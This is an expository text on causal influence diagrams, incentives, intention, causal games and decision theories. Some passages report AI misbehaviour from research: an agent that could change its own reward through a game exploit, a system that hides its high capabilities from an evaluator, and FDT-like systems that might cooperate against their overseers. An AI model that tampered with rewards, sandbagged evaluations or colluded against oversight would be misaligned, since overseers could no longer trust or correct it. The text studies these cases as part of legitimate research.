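Every variable that passes this test also passes the test for value of control, but in a particular model a variable can have an instrumental control incentive without having value of control. On a floor with no ice, for example, the mouse already controls its position perfectly, so further control is worth nothing. Its position still has an instrumental control incentive, because the mouse would get 0.10 instead of 0.90 if it ended up where "left" leads.

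### Why the 2019 definition changed

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues originally used value of control to define incentives, saying that an agent had an "intervention incentive" on any variable with positive value of control. They recognised that this included variables the agent could do nothing about, and remarked that people may wish gravity were weaker.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues object that this definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. Under it, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring it about. Their replacement, the "control incentive", requires that the agent's decision affect the variable. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues renamed this the "instrumental control incentive" and kept value of control as a separate concept.

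The older concept, value of control, is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to change its own reward. A designer who didn't know this would draw no arrow from the moves to the reward mechanism, so the diagram would show no instrumental control incentive on the mechanism. The mechanism would still have value of control, which is a reason to check whether the agent could influence it in a way the diagram leaves out.

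The newer test can also compare training methods. *MONA* (2025) applies it to single actions in a longer interaction. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent's action can affect its utility through every later state and reward, so the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on all of them. *MONA*'s method scores each action only by the reward at that step and an overseer's approval. The graph then allows such incentives on that reward, the approval and the next state, but not on later states.

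### What does an agent intend?

The mouse's position and the draught both have instrumental control incentives, but the mouse goes right because of where it will end up, despite the cold. Definitions of intention are meant to capture this difference.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act if its action made no difference to X. Suppose X is as it would be after the chosen action a, whatever the agent does. If some alternative a′ is then at least as good as a, the agent intended to affect X:

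E(U_{a′, X_a}) ≥ E(U_a)

This reverses the earlier counterfactual. The test for an incentive keeps the action and changes X, while the test for intention changes the action and keeps X. These are the results for the mouse with the draught, whose expected utility is 0.60:

| Variable | Mouse goes right, variable as if it had gone left | Mouse goes left, variable as if it had gone right | Instrumental control incentive | Intention to affect it |
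|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.20 | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| Getting cold | 0.70 | 0.20 | yes | no |
| Cheese | 0.60 | 0.30 | no | no |

If the mouse were sure to end up where "right" leads whichever direction it chose, it would go left to stay warm. It would still go right if it were sure to get cold either way.

An agent can have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a minimal set of variables that would remove the reason to act if they were all held fixed. In one of their examples, a philanthropist, Daniel, can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs him 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 8 after subtracting the cost.

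Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. Doing nothing would be worth only 5 if the 5 schools were guaranteed, only 4 if the 4 clinics were, and 9 if both were. But if the comparison includes the other programme, guaranteeing the 5 schools alone makes that programme worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8, so the definition implies that he intended to support only schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose which alternatives to compare and accept that people may disagree about the choice.

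What an agent intends also depends on the choice of variables. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intends the collision but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, they intend the death as well.

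#### From variables to outcomes

A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends a particular outcome of a variable if it intends to affect that variable and the outcome is the best of those it considers possible.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) find that this rule can wrongly count outcomes that the agent has no influence over and leave out the ones that motivated the action. Suppose the cook occasionally gives the mouse an extra-large piece of cheese, whichever way it went. This is the mouse's best possible meal, so the rule implies that the mouse goes right to get the large piece and not to get the ordinary one.

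Ward and colleagues instead hold an outcome fixed only in some runs, that is, for some settings of the noise. They look for the smallest sets of variables and runs that, if held fixed, would make an alternative policy at least as good. These sets never include runs in which the cook hands out the large piece, because the mouse's choice made no difference to its meal. The mouse therefore intends to get the ordinary piece in runs where going right gets it there. Less plausibly, under this definition a mouse also intends to get the cheese when it aims right, slips to the left and lands on the cheese by luck, because choosing left would have taken it away from the cheese.

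An agent can intend an outcome in this sense only if there is a directed path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Ward and colleagues prove that this condition is sound and complete, so the graphical test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive. The graph doesn't show whether an effect raises or lowers the agent's utility, so we can't use it to distinguish the mouse's position from the draught.

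### Testing trained systems for intention

These definitions use the agent's own beliefs and utility, which are hard to determine for a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version, which tests whether the system changes its policy when an outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system behaves optimally after every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains from doing so.

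They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it continued to the end of the level, so it was not going there only to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

In tests published in February 2024, Ward and colleagues tried the same approach on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended the user to get help. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said it, but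 not when the user said "apple".

In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also gave GPT-4 evidence about the user and the task.

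Ward, Yang and colleagues turned the method into multiple-choice benchmarks in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (October 2024). In the helpfulness benchmark, a model scored a point if it chose a helpful response and then switched to a different helpful one once the first response's outcome was guaranteed. The smallest models scored lowest, and the largest models from several developers had nearly perfect scores. The score partly measures whether a model can follow the change in the story, so the trend does not show that larger models have better intentions.

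Another benchmark tested for unethical means to an end, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get the superior's job. Llama-13b-chat got the lowest score for unethical intent, but this reflects a failure to adapt, since it usually chose the unethical action whether or not the action served the goal.

### Strength, side effects and imperfect agents

The graphical test gives only a yes or no answer. If the mouse kept its footing 51% of the time instead of 75%, ending up where "left" leads would lower its expected utility by 0.016 instead of 0.40, but its position would pass the test in both cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives. Designers can calculate the size of the natural indirect effect if they have a model with numbers, but they often have only the graph.

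The test also excludes side effects that don't affect the agent's utility. Suppose a vase stands in the right-hand square and breaks whenever the mouse arrives. Every optimal mouse breaks it 75% of the time, but there is no path from the vase to the utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the vase. Definitions of intention that require the agent to want the outcome also exclude the broken vase, although the law sometimes treats near-certain side effects as indirectly intended.

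Carey, Langlois and colleagues warn that having no incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. The mouse has no incentive to break the vase, but its incentive to be in that square has the same result. This matters for proposals to stop content recommenders from manipulating users, or agents from tampering with their rewards, by removing an incentive.

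The single-agent test can be misleading when there is a second learning system. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions to get high scores from the critic, which learns to predict the reward. The critic scores an action before its consequences occur, so no path runs from the action through the resulting state to the actor's utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that the actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic's scores reflect the rewards that follow.

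Finally, training may not find an optimal policy. A recommender too weak to learn how posts change opinions will not exploit the effect, but a more capable one with the same objective might. An instrumental control incentive is therefore better evidence of what further training could produce than of what a particular system is doing now.

Even an optimal policy may be unable to adapt once training ends. If someone moves the cheese, a policy that no longer learns keeps going right, so under the behavioural test it does not intend to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues argue that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that created it, since retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

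*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) makes a similar point using a legal definition of intent, under which an agent intends an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. For a reinforcement learning agent, the reward could stand in for wanting. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that tend to bring about the rewarded outcome, roughly as acting on such a belief would, though the paper notes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

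## What changes if the agent knows about the intervention?

Suppose someone starts putting the mouse's cheese on the left most of the time, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. A mouse that has already settled on always going right keeps doing so, and its chance of reaching the cheese falls to

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that learns of the change before choosing its policy always goes left instead, which gives 0.70.

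Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call an intervention post-policy if the agent can't adapt its policy to it, and pre-policy if the agent can. Despite their names, the terms distinguish interventions by what the agent knows when it chooses, not by when they happen. If someone moves the cheese a week before the mouse arrives and the mouse never finds out, the intervention is still post-policy.

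An agent with a fixed policy can still change its behaviour. For example, a mouse whose policy is to head for where it smells cheese will go left more often after the intervention, and will still succeed 75% of the time.

For systems that learn, Kenton and colleagues interpret the distinction using repeated episodes. A pre-policy intervention applies in every episode, so the mouse can learn from its failures. A post-policy intervention applies in one episode after learning has finished. To predict how a trained system will behave in a new environment, developers should therefore ask a post-policy question if they plan to deploy it as is, and a pre-policy question if they plan to retrain it there first.

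The incentive concepts use both kinds of intervention. The test for a response incentive changes a variable while holding the policy fixed, which is a post-policy intervention. Value of control compares the best policies with and without a change to a variable's function, so the change is a pre-policy intervention.

### Building a mechanised graph

The mouse's CID can't show the difference, because it has no path along the arrows from the cheese's location to the mouse's choice. A mechanised graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, meaning how that variable depends on its parents. The mouse's graph gains four mechanism variables, each with an arrow to the variable it governs:

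| Mechanism variable | Variable it governs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Θ_X | X, the mouse's position | the mouse keeps its footing with probability 0.75 |
| Θ_C | C, the cheese's location | on the right with probability 0.9 |
| Θ_U | U, the utility | 1 if X = C, otherwise 0 |
| Π_D | D, the choice | the mouse's decision rule |

The next step is to draw an arrow into Π_D from every mechanism variable that could affect which decision rule is best. Here all three others qualify, because going left would be better if the mouse usually slipped to the opposite side, if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the mouse disliked cheese.

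The last step is to add a rationality relation, which lists the decision rules the agent might adopt for each setting of the mechanisms with arrows into Π_D. Usually these are the rules that maximise expected utility. With the original numbers, the list contains only "always go right". If the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, the list would contain every rule, which is why Hammond and colleagues use a relation instead of a function. A rationality relation can also describe an agent that accepts any policy close enough to the best one, or an agent that acts at random.

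The two kinds of intervention now act on different nodes. A pre-policy intervention changes Θ_C. Its effects follow the arrows Θ_C → C and Θ_C → Π_D, so the cheese moves and the mouse changes its rule. A post-policy intervention acts on the ordinary variable C and leaves Θ_C unchanged. Since no arrow runs from C to Π_D, the mouse's rule stays the same.

The arrows between mechanisms violate Pearl's assumption that an action can override one mechanism without affecting the others. When the mouse adapts to a change in where the cheese goes, the mechanism behind its choice changes too. Hammond and colleagues note that Dawid had already drawn diagrams with mechanism nodes but had not examined how the mechanisms depend on one another. Graphs that show these dependencies can also represent predictors of an agent's choice and help identify which variables are decisions.

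### Which mechanisms matter to a decision?

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, call one decision rule strategically relevant to another decision if changing the rule can make a choice that was optimal there stop being optimal. Their graphical test for this, s-reachability, also works for the mechanisms of chance and utility variables. Let M_V be the mechanism of a variable V, and ignore all arrows between mechanisms. M_V is relevant to a decision D unless the graph implies

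M_V ⊥ U_D | D, all observations at D

where U_D is the set of the agent's utility nodes that D can affect. This is almost the same as the test for requisite observations, with a mechanism in place of an observation. The agent may need to know how V works if there is an open path from M_V to its utility, given what it will see and do.

If the mouse can't smell the cheese, the path Θ_C → C → U is open, so Θ_C is relevant. If it can smell exactly where the cheese is, observing C blocks the path. Going to the cheese is then optimal however often the cheese is on each side, so the mouse doesn't need to know the odds.

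Like the test for requisite observations, this one is sound and complete, but which mechanisms matter depends on how strictly one defines rationality. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that can smell it loses nothing by having a foolish rule for when it smells cheese on the left, so "always go right" is as good as "go where the cheese is". "Always go right" becomes worse as soon as the cheese is sometimes on the left, so the list of best rules depends on Θ_C. s-reachability is the right test for agents whose rules are sensible even in situations that never arise. For agents that only need to do well on average, Hammond and colleagues give a broader test, which also counts any mechanism that can affect what the agent observes.

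### Diagrams with several agents

Koller and Milch developed their test for games. In a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), each decision and each utility belongs to one of several agents. In their main example, Alice is considering building a patio, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks the view of the ocean. She could secretly poison the tree. Bob can see whether it is sick, but not why, and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then sees whether a doctor has come and decides whether to build.

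Whether Alice should poison the tree depends on Bob's rule for calling the doctor, because the doctor might save it. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because once he sees that the tree is sick, its chance of survival is the same whatever the cause. We can therefore work out Bob's best rule first and then use it to find Alice's. A MAID can also be much smaller than the corresponding game tree. Koller and Milch describe landowners along a new road who each see only what their neighbours immediately to the north have built. The MAID grows in proportion to the number of landowners, while the game tree grows exponentially.

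An agent that sees another agent's action may still need to know the decision rule behind it. In a simple card game, Ann looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and Ben sees only whether she bets. What Ben can infer about the card from her decision depends on how often Ann bluffs. In the graph, the bet is a collider between the card and Ann's decision rule, so observing it opens the path between them.

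Ann's best rule also depends on how Ben responds to bets, so their decision rules have arrows to each other. Mechanised graphs can contain such cycles, even though the arrows between ordinary variables can't form them. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own. If every agent has sufficient recall, at least one equilibrium exists, but there may be many.

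Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID whose arrows are causal, so a CID is a causal game with one agent. Because a game can have several equilibria, they answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium. One can then find the highest or lowest value, or check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium.

### The hiring game

Hammond and colleagues work through a game based on the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. A firm sees this decision but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to hire them.

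- **Worker:** a job is worth 5. University costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one.
- **Firm:** hiring a hard worker is worth 3 and hiring a lazy one −2. Rejecting a hard worker is worth −1 and rejecting a lazy one 0.

If a share q of some group of applicants is hard-working, hiring from that group is worth 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2 per applicant, and rejecting them is worth −q. The firm should therefore hire them if q is above 1/3. This leads to three types of equilibrium:

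| Who goes to university | Graduates the firm hires | Non-graduates the firm hires | Workers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | any share | all | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | all | 80% | 4 |
| Everybody | all | between 0 and 60% | 3.5 |

In the equilibrium where everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, half of the graduates are hard-working, so the firm gets 0.5 on average by hiring them and would get −0.5 by rejecting them. Hard workers get 4 and lazy ones get 3, whereas either would get 0 without a degree. Refusing to hire non-graduates doesn't reduce the firm's payoff, because there aren't any.

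Now suppose the government intervenes on the worker's decision itself by barring everyone from university. If it does this after the policies are fixed, the firm applies its old rule to applicants without degrees and hires nobody. The workers get 0 and the firm gets −0.5.

If the firm learns of the bar before choosing its policy, the intervention is on the worker's decision rule, and the firm responds to it. It knows that half of the applicants without degrees are hard-working, so it hires everyone. The workers now get 5, more than before the bar, and the firm still gets 0.5.

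Depending on the equilibrium, a bar imposed after the policies are fixed leaves the firm hiring all of the workers, 80% of them, or any share from none to 60%. If the firm knows about the bar in advance, it hires everyone, whichever equilibrium the game would otherwise have reached.

The game also separates both kinds of intervention from observation. If we merely observe that a worker went to university, the equilibrium in which nobody goes is ruled out. The worker's expected payoff is 4 if only hard workers go, and 3.5 if everybody does. If we instead send a worker to university after the policies are fixed, the worker might be lazy, so the average cost is 1.5 and the expected payoff is 3.5 in both of those equilibria. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, the firm could treat a graduate in any way, so the expected payoff could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. (Hammond and colleagues list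 only the two endpoints.)

Suppose next that a lottery sends half of the workers to university. If the firm knows this in advance, a degree gives it no information about a worker, so it hires everyone and the workers get 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 on average. If the firm doesn't know and hires only graduates, the workers get 0.5 × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75 on average. Workers don't choose by lottery in any equilibrium, so the question of what follows from observing them do so has no answer.

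A set of answers may be too wide to be useful. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) adds a rule for selecting an equilibrium to the model, and solves the model again after each intervention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead try to influence which equilibrium a team of learning agents reaches. When several equilibria are equally good for the team's main task, the researchers give one agent an extra input that steers it towards the equilibrium they prefer, and the other agents adapt to that agent. This could help with cars merging onto a highway, where instructing every car at once is impractical. The researchers found the method effective in simulated environments and in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

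### Interventions that only some agents know about

When the government bars everyone from university, only the firm's knowledge matters, because the workers have no choice left to make. In other cases, several agents can adapt, and each may know about different changes. For example, only the worker might know about another job offer they have, and only the firm might know about its new hiring quota.

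Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, build all such changes from four primitive interventions:

- changing how an ordinary variable depends on its parents, for example by fixing it at a constant
- changing a mechanism variable, for example by fixing a decision rule or replacing a rationality relation
- adding an ordinary variable
- removing an ordinary variable

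They prove that these are sound and complete, meaning that each is a valid causal intervention and every causal intervention is some combination of them. Completeness is easy to show, because one can always add all the variables of the new game, remove all those of the old one, and attach the new rationality relations.

Mishra and colleagues show that primitive interventions can always be ordered so that applying them one by one produces, at some step, the game as each agent sees it. This works even if the agents know about unrelated changes, because later steps can undo earlier ones. To predict the outcome, one applies the steps until the game matches some agent's view, solves that game, fixes the agent's policy and continues. An intervention is fully post-policy for an agent that knows about none of the changes and fully pre-policy for one that knows about all of them. The calculation is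 intractable in general, so it is practical only for small or simply structured games.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the method. If Alice and Bob both stay silent, each serves one year. If both betray each other, each serves two. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the other serves five. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and they serve four years in total.

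Suppose the authorities decide to free both prisoners if both stay silent, but tell only Alice. In the game she sees, mutual silence is now an equilibrium, along with mutual betrayal. Bob sees the old game and betrays her. If Alice is equally likely to choose either option, they serve a total of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years on average, so the offer of a shorter sentence increases their total time in prison. The result depends on how often Alice stays silent, and her payoffs don't determine this, because even if she expected Bob to stay silent, she would go free whether she stayed silent or betrayed him.

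The same approach covers commitment. In this game, a leader chooses the row and a follower chooses the column. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the only equilibrium is top and left, which gives the leader 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. This commitment is an intervention on the leader's decision rule, and it is pre-policy for the follower. If the leader commits secretly, the follower still plays left and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, but that is the leader's payoff without the commitment.) The leader's best commitment is to play top with probability 2/3 and bottom with probability 1/3. The follower is then indifferent between left and right,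 and if it chooses right, the leader gets 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 3 ≈ 3.67.

Interventions on ordinary variables can also change which mechanisms depend on each other. If everyone has to go to university and the firm knows it, the worker's decision rule no longer affects who goes, so the arrow from that rule to the firm's disappears from the mechanised graph. Hiding degrees from the firm removes the same arrow. Mishra and colleagues propose looking for the smallest set of variables a designer must intervene on to remove an unwanted dependence of this kind.

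For numerical goals, they suggest the demanding standard that the worst equilibrium after a change be at least as good as the best one before it. If the goal is employment, barring university in advance meets this standard, because the firm then always hires everyone.

### What the agents have to know

In the hiring game, the pre-policy answer requires the firm to know about the bar, that half of the workers are hard-working, and that the bar applies to all of them. If the firm believed that only lazy workers lacked degrees, it would still hire nobody. Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the game's parameter values, which amounts to the common prior assumption of game theory.

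The modeller must also know how the agents choose. Rejecting everyone after the bar lowers the firm's average payoff by 1 per worker compared with hiring everyone. A firm that accepts any policy with an average payoff within 1 of the best might keep its old rule even if it fully understands the new situation.

Mishra and colleagues only partly relax the assumption of shared knowledge. Different agents can see different versions of the game, but each one chooses as if the others saw the same version it does. Alice considers staying silent because she doesn't take into account that Bob may not know about the offer.

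Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, give an example in which an AI system is wrong about what its human evaluator knows and wants. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it chooses which level to show. It wants the human to deploy it. The human can see its true level and wants to deploy it only if it shows that level honestly. But the system believes that the human can't see its true level and wants to deploy it only if it is weak. It therefore always shows low capabilities, and the human rejects it whenever its capabilities are high.

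This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the real game, in which a strong system would do better to be honest. It is also not an equilibrium of the game the system believes it is playing, in which the human would deploy the system. Nash equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to behaviour when agents are mistaken about the game.

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) had already allowed agents to have conflicting beliefs about how other agents make decisions. Foxabbott and colleagues give each agent its own diagram of the game, together with beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, about their beliefs, and so on to a finite depth. They start at the deepest level and work back, giving each agent the best response to what it expects the others to do. The modeller must therefore specify what the system under evaluation believes about the purpose of the evaluation and about what the human can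 see.

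## What should be intervened on when the agent's choice is predicted?

In the hiring game, the firm's best policy depends on the worker's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor responds to the agent's decision rule before the agent chooses. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor has been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

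Conditioning on the act favours taking one box:

E(U | one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

E(U | both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Intervening on the act leaves the prediction alone. If the opaque box is full with probability q, then

E(U | do(one box)) = q × $1,000,000

E(U | do(both boxes)) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is therefore $1,000 better, whatever q is.

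Conditioning favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that problems with this structure are fairly common, for example when employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy. Someone predicting an AI system's choices may even have its source code.

In a correct single-decision CID, conditioning on the decision gives the same answer as intervening on it, because the agent observes everything its choice depends on apart from independent noise. Newcomb's problem breaks this condition because the agent doesn't observe something about itself that influences both its choice and the prediction.

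### Three operations on one graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the common cause of the choice and the prediction as the agent's decision rule. D is the choice, P is the prediction and U is the money. The ordinary arrows are D → U and P → U, with none between D and P. The mechanised graph adds Π_D → D and Π_D → Θ_P → P, where Π_D is the decision rule and Θ_P is how the predictor predicts, which depends on that rule. Unlike in a CID, the decision has a probability distribution, which describes what the agent expects itself to do.

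Three decision theories perform different operations on this graph. Here o stands for whatever the agent has observed, which in Newcomb's problem is nothing.

- **Evidential decision theory (EDT)** conditions on the decision: E(U | D = d, o). The path D ← Π_D → Θ_P → P → U is open, so the choice is evidence about the prediction. EDT recommends one box.
- **Causal decision theory (CDT)** intervenes on the decision: E(U | do(D = d), o). This deletes the arrow Π_D → D, so the choice carries no information about the prediction. CDT recommends both boxes.
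- **Functional decision theory (FDT)** intervenes on the decision rule: E(U | do(Π_D = π)). A different rule changes the prediction as well as the choice, so FDT recommends one box.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares contrast their functional decision theory (FDT) with causal decision theory (CDT). A CDT agent intervenes on a physical fact about how its body behaves, while an FDT agent intervenes on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves.

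In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box nearly always leave as millionaires, and people who take both almost never do. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that those who took both boxes got all the money that was available to them. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% taking one.

### A parasite and a kitten

A medical case turns the tables on EDT. Half of the population has a parasite that makes people like cats. When someone hands them a kitten, 80% of infected people pet it, and 20% of healthy people do. Petting is worth 1, and having the parasite costs 10. Everitt, Leike and Hutter calculate these values:

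| Option | Conditioning on the act | Intervening on the act |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 0.8 × (−10) + 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−10) + 1 = −4 |
| Leave it alone | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

EDT recommends leaving the kitten alone, although petting it can't infect anyone. CDT recommends petting it.

FDT agrees with CDT here. The parasite influences which rule a person follows, so the arrows are parasite → Π_D → D. An intervention on the rule deletes the first arrow and leaves the probability of infection at one half. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow to the prediction starts at the rule, so the intervention does not delete it.

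Everitt, Leike and Hutter judge a decision theory by how much utility it gets, and conclude that CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails with the kitten. But they apply a different standard to each problem. People who leave the kitten alone do better on average than those who pet it, with an average utility of −2 rather than −7. Petting gives more utility only if we hold the parasite fixed, while taking one box gives more only if we let the prediction vary with the choice. Intervening on the decision rule does both, which is a large part of FDT's appeal, but a causal theorist would hold the prediction fixed too.

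EDT's defenders reply that the parasite presumably works by making people want to pet the kitten, and a person can notice that desire. Once they have noticed it, petting gives them no further evidence of infection and is worth 1. The same solution worked for the gambler who noticed her inclination. It fails if the hidden cause also affects whether people follow through on their desires. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives the example of a predictor that takes into account both a person's inclination and whether they act on it.

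### Clear boxes and identical twins

FDT differs from CDT in more than one way. To separate the differences, MacDermott and colleagues use two further problems.

In the first, both boxes are clear. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million learns nothing more about the prediction from its own choice, since observing P blocks the path. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend taking both boxes. Agents who follow this advice get $11,000 on average, because they usually find the second box empty. Agents who would take only a full second box, but take both if it is empty, get

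0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

EDT and CDT agents would choose to bind themselves to this rule in advance. An FDT agent follows the rule without being bound, because it evaluates rules and doesn't condition on what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues call this property updatelessness. Both features are needed, because an agent that chose a rule but still conditioned on seeing the full box would take both boxes.

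If the predictor forecast the choice itself, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box when the second is empty and both when it is full. The graph would have a cycle, because the choice and the prediction would depend on each other. Letting the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule instead avoids the cycle.

The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical source code. Physically, the code is a common cause of both players' rules, so changing one player's rule leaves the other's unchanged, and defecting is better. FDT treats the opponent's rule as a logical consequence of the agent's own, as if the intervention changed what the code does wherever it runs. Under this treatment, the opponent cooperates if the agent does.

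Combining the choices gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Clear boxes | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

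The theories also need different data. EDT needs only observations of similar agents making the same choice. CDT needs an experiment that assigns actions at random, without the predictor foreseeing the assignments. Updateless CDT needs random assignment of decision rules. Nobody knows what experiment FDT would need, because no formal theory describes what follows from changing a logical fact. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest updateless EDT, which conditions on the decision rule, as an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to differ only in cases like the parasite, and the researchers question whether those cases are well defined.

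The choice of decision theory also affects the incentive tests. In the graph of Newcomb's problem, there is no instrumental control incentive on the prediction because the decision doesn't affect the prediction. Yet an agent that chooses its decision rule would choose it partly for the rule's effect on the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues mention safety proposals in which several AI systems police one another. These proposals may rely on each system defecting against the others, but systems that reason like FDT agents could instead cooperate against their overseers.

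### Is a genuine choice an intervention?

Glymour and Meek (1994) try to dissolve the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists by suggesting that both can use the same formula, conditional expected utility, but disagree about which event to condition on. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes their view that the camps have "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" when someone decides. Causal theorists think that an intervention occurs, while evidential theorists think it doesn't.

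The agent's act of setting D can be represented in the graph by a node I that has no parents and an arrow to D. Every path from I to the prediction P contains a collider, either D, where the arrows from I and Π_D meet, or U, where the arrows from D and P meet. I and P are therefore independent, so conditioning on I = "one box" gives the same result as do(one box), and the agent should take both boxes.

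But someone facing a predictor that has been right 99% of the time has little reason to think they are intervening in this sense. If the choice were independent of the prediction, the predictor could do no better than always guessing the more common choice. Stern describes a possible reply, that norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices and that a genuine choice is an intervention. On this view, the agent should admit that it is probably not making a genuine choice, but decide as if it were.

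Schwarz argues against this step in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. Suppose the agent's character fully determines the choice, and the predictor errs only because it reads character imperfectly. Then nothing in the world corresponds to I. A robot could be in this position and would still have a decision to make. Or suppose random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes settle the choice. These count as interventions in the technical sense, because they are independent of everything else that matters, but they have nothing to do with what the agent wants. These cases refute the view that I is a real event that every choice must involve, but they don't count against using do(d) to evaluate options.

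*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) defends the interventionist reading and extends it to what Hitchcock calls exotic situations, such as those with crystal balls or time travellers. These situations are hard for the interventionist reading because foreknowledge can make even a true intervention evidence about things it doesn't cause. In an example from Stern, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, which could be caused by smoking or by a much more dangerous genetic condition. Suppose that one in ten babies has the condition, and that a baby is underweight exactly when it has the condition or its mother smokes. Given the oracle's news, the probability of the condition is 0.1 if she smokes and 1 if she doesn't. Smoking is therefore evidence that the baby doesn't have the condition, even though it can't alter the baby's genes.

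The birthweight is a collider between the intervention and the condition, and the oracle opens the path between them by revealing it. An ordinary CID can't represent this case because the agent sees an effect of its decision before deciding. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that one version of causal decision theory faces no new threat from foreknowledge, though he expects some to reject the lessons that lead to that version.

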